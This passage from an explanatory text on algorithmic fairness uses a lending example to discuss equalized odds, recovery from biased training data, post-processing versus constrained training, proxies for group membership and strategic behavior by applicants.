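This is quick to compute, but it can be far too optimistic. For example, it permits the lender an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20% in both groups. Group B's accuracy would then be 88%, the same as now, so the method predicts that equalized odds won't reduce accuracy. But group B's curve can't reach that point, since its FNR is 32% at an FPR of 10%. Chai and colleagues present their frontier as an upper limit, and the real optimum may be well below it, which matters when the frontier is used to judge a method.

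When the ROC curves are concave, changing a finished classifier's labels at random is provably never the best way to equalize error rates, because adjusting the cut-offs as well gives the same true positive rate with fewer false positives. For the lender, random changes alone give an error of 18.6%, compared with 17.2% when the cut-offs are also adjusted.

### When biased records reverse the trade-off

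This section has so far assumed that the recorded outcomes are correct. If the training data are biased against one group (Group B), a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate. Blum and Stangl (2019) analyze two such biases in *Recovering from Biased Data*. Under "under-representation bias", each positive case in Group B stays in the training data only with probability β. Under "labeling bias", each positive case in Group B is relabeled negative with probability ν.

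In an illustrative example, Group A has 2,700 people and Group B has 900. The best possible classifier accepts half of each group and misclassifies a third of the people on each side of its boundary. In Group B, it accepts 300 positives and 150 negatives, and rejects 150 positives and 300 negatives. Now suppose two thirds of Group B's positives are missing from the training data. Among the Group B members whom the best classifier would accept, the data now contain 100 positives and 150 negatives, so ordinary training makes fewer errors on the data by rejecting everyone in Group B.

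Equal opportunity prevents this because a learner that rejects all of Group B must also reject all of Group A. Rejecting everyone would remove 50 apparent errors in Group B but add 450 in Group A, so the learner keeps the best classifier. That classifier satisfies the constraint even on the damaged data. The positives were lost at random, so it still accepts two thirds of those that remain in Group B, the same TPR as in Group A.

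Under labeling bias, the best classifier still satisfies equal opportunity but violates equalized odds. Suppose two thirds of Group B's positives are labeled negative in the data. The best classifier's TPR is still two thirds in both groups, but it appears to accept 350 of Group B's 750 negatives, an FPR of 47%, against 33% in Group A. The gap arises because many of those 350 are positives with the wrong label. A limit on the FPR gap would therefore push the learner away from the best classifier.

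Blum and Stangl allow both biases at once and let negatives go missing too. If r is Group B's share of the population and η the best classifier's error rate, training with equal opportunity recovers that classifier when both of these hold:

- (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0
- (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

Here β₊ and β₋ are the chances that a positive case and a negative case from Group B, respectively, stay in the data. If the first condition fails, rejecting everyone looks best, and if the second fails, accepting everyone looks best. When Group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, both conditions hold however severe the bias is. In the labeling example, the constraint would fail if the groups were the same size, because rejecting everyone would then avoid 250 apparent errors in Group B and add only 150 in Group A.

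Another remedy is to give Group B's recorded positives more weight until they make up the same share as in Group A. This works against either bias alone but can fail when they occur together, because lost negatives can cancel out mislabeled positives and make the overall share of positives look normal. Requiring equal selection rates fails under both biases.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the two groups have the same true base rate, that the best classifier's errors are spread evenly, and that the data are unlimited. The lender's recorded base rates of 50% and 20% would arise if the groups were really identical and three quarters of Group B's good borrowers were missing from the records. They would also arise if the difference were real, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply. The lender can't tell which is true from the records alone, so it has to find out how they were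 produced.

### Training with constraints or adjusting afterwards

Tang and Zhang proved that constrained training can, in theory, do at least as well as adjusting a model's predictions after training. But Cruz and Hardt's experiments on census data found no advantage over training one accurate model and setting a separate cut-off for each group. They repeated the comparison with only two racial groups, and on a survey of medical spending, and reached the same conclusion across 11,000 trained models.

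On three of the five census tasks, the model with the most accurate underlying scores came from a fairness method. Two of these models were trained on data processed to remove correlations with group membership, and the third came from Agarwal and colleagues' grid search. Fairness methods may therefore improve a model's scores even when the cut-offs equalize the error rates. One possible reason is that some of these methods use far more computing time. Exponentiated gradient, for example, took about ten times as long to train as a plain boosted model.

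The theory behind adjustment also has gaps. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee requires a score close to the best possible one in squared error, and Woodworth and colleagues give counterexamples for some other cases, which Cruz and Hardt acknowledge. Chai and colleagues add that the rates a model can reach on the training data may differ from those it can reach on new data, so an adjustment that looks ideal on one sample may be impossible on another. As a compromise for neural networks, they propose freezing most of the network and retraining the last layer with a separate offset for each group, and they prove that this improves on the older adjustment methods.

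Separate cut-offs for each group are the sensible first attempt for someone with tabular data and permission to use group membership. They take little compute, work with any model that produces scores, and don't require retraining when the tolerance changes.

### Using group membership at the moment of decision

Diana and colleagues say that using protected attributes as inputs to a prediction is illegal in fields such as credit and insurance. If that applies to the lender, it cannot use separate cut-offs or the version of minimum rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues tested, which gives each group its own offset. It can still use methods such as the minimax algorithm and FairGBM, which use group membership only to set penalties during training.

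The restriction worsens the classifier's performance when the other features are weak predictors of group membership, because the learner then can't adjust the groups' rates separately. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider this case more worrying than ordinary levelling down, since the gap may close by making every group worse off, including the one the constraint was meant to help.

If the other features reveal a lot about group membership, it makes little difference whether a classifier also uses group membership directly. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, adjust a finished model without asking for anyone's group. They use the other features to estimate how likely each person is to belong to each combination of group and outcome, and use those probabilities in the penalties. Their method also handles more than two classes.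 Its guarantees depend on how good the estimates are, and on there being some classifier that meets all the limits by some margin.

Suppose two applicants each have a 50% chance of repaying, and the lender uses the earlier multiplier of 0.05 on Group B's low TPR. Based on their features, the first applicant, if creditworthy, has an estimated 60% chance of being in Group B, and the second has a 10% chance. The adjustment lowers the expected penalty for accepting the first from 0.50 to 0.42 and raises it for the second to 0.55. Rejecting either one carries a penalty of 0.50, so the first gets the loan and the second doesn't. An estimate of group membership decided both cases, even though the lender never asked about it. Training with group-based penalties can produce the same pattern less visibly, and leaving the group out of the inputs doesn't by itself settle whether the lender has treated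 people differently because of it.

### When people respond to the classifier

So far the number of qualified people has been fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, people choose whether to comply with a requirement, such as repaying a loan. Complying has a private cost c, and a positive label brings a benefit r, called the stakes. Complying raises a person's chance of a positive label from the FPR to the TPR, so people comply when

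c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

A group's base rate is then the share of its members whose cost is low enough, and it changes when the classifier does.

In this model, levelling down also weakens Group A's incentive to repay. Equalized odds lowers TPR − FPR in Group A from 0.70 to 0.557, so being a good borrower makes less difference to the lending decision. It barely changes the gap in Group B, where it was 0.55. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to each applicant and the cost of being a good borrower follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centered so that 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B repay today. Group A's repayment rate would then fall to about 44%.

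The model also offers a way around the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive value, which exists only when base rates differ. The decision-maker first equalizes the error rates, by randomizing if necessary, and then adjusts the stakes until both groups comply equally often. The paper gives three examples with normally distributed costs:

| Mean cost (standard deviation), X and Y | Would comply with no reward, X and Y | Stakes | Comply afterwards, both groups |
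|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | Zero for X, positive for Y | 50% |
| 0 (2) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | Equal and positive | 84% |
| 0 (2) and −1 (1) | 50% and 84% | Equal and negative | 16% |

In the second example, the same reward lifts both groups to the same high rate. This is possible only if equal shares of the two groups have costs below some common threshold of zero or more. In the third example, equal stakes can equalize behavior only by punishing people who comply, which is again levelling down, this time of conduct.

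When all of one group's costs are higher, as in the first example, equal predictive value requires different stakes for the two groups. Under the same normal distributions, a loan would have to be worth about 2.2 times as much to Group B as to Group A, perhaps through a lower interest rate. Two approved applicants could then get different terms because of their group, and a lender that may not use group membership to approve a loan is unlikely to be allowed to use it to price one.

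The model applies only where people know the rule and can still change their behavior. It fits tax compliance or loan repayment better than a medical diagnosis or a criminal record, which incentives can't change. The paper's construction shows that suitable stakes exist, but it does not minimize their cost, and the paper leaves open whether unequal stakes are ever the right remedy.
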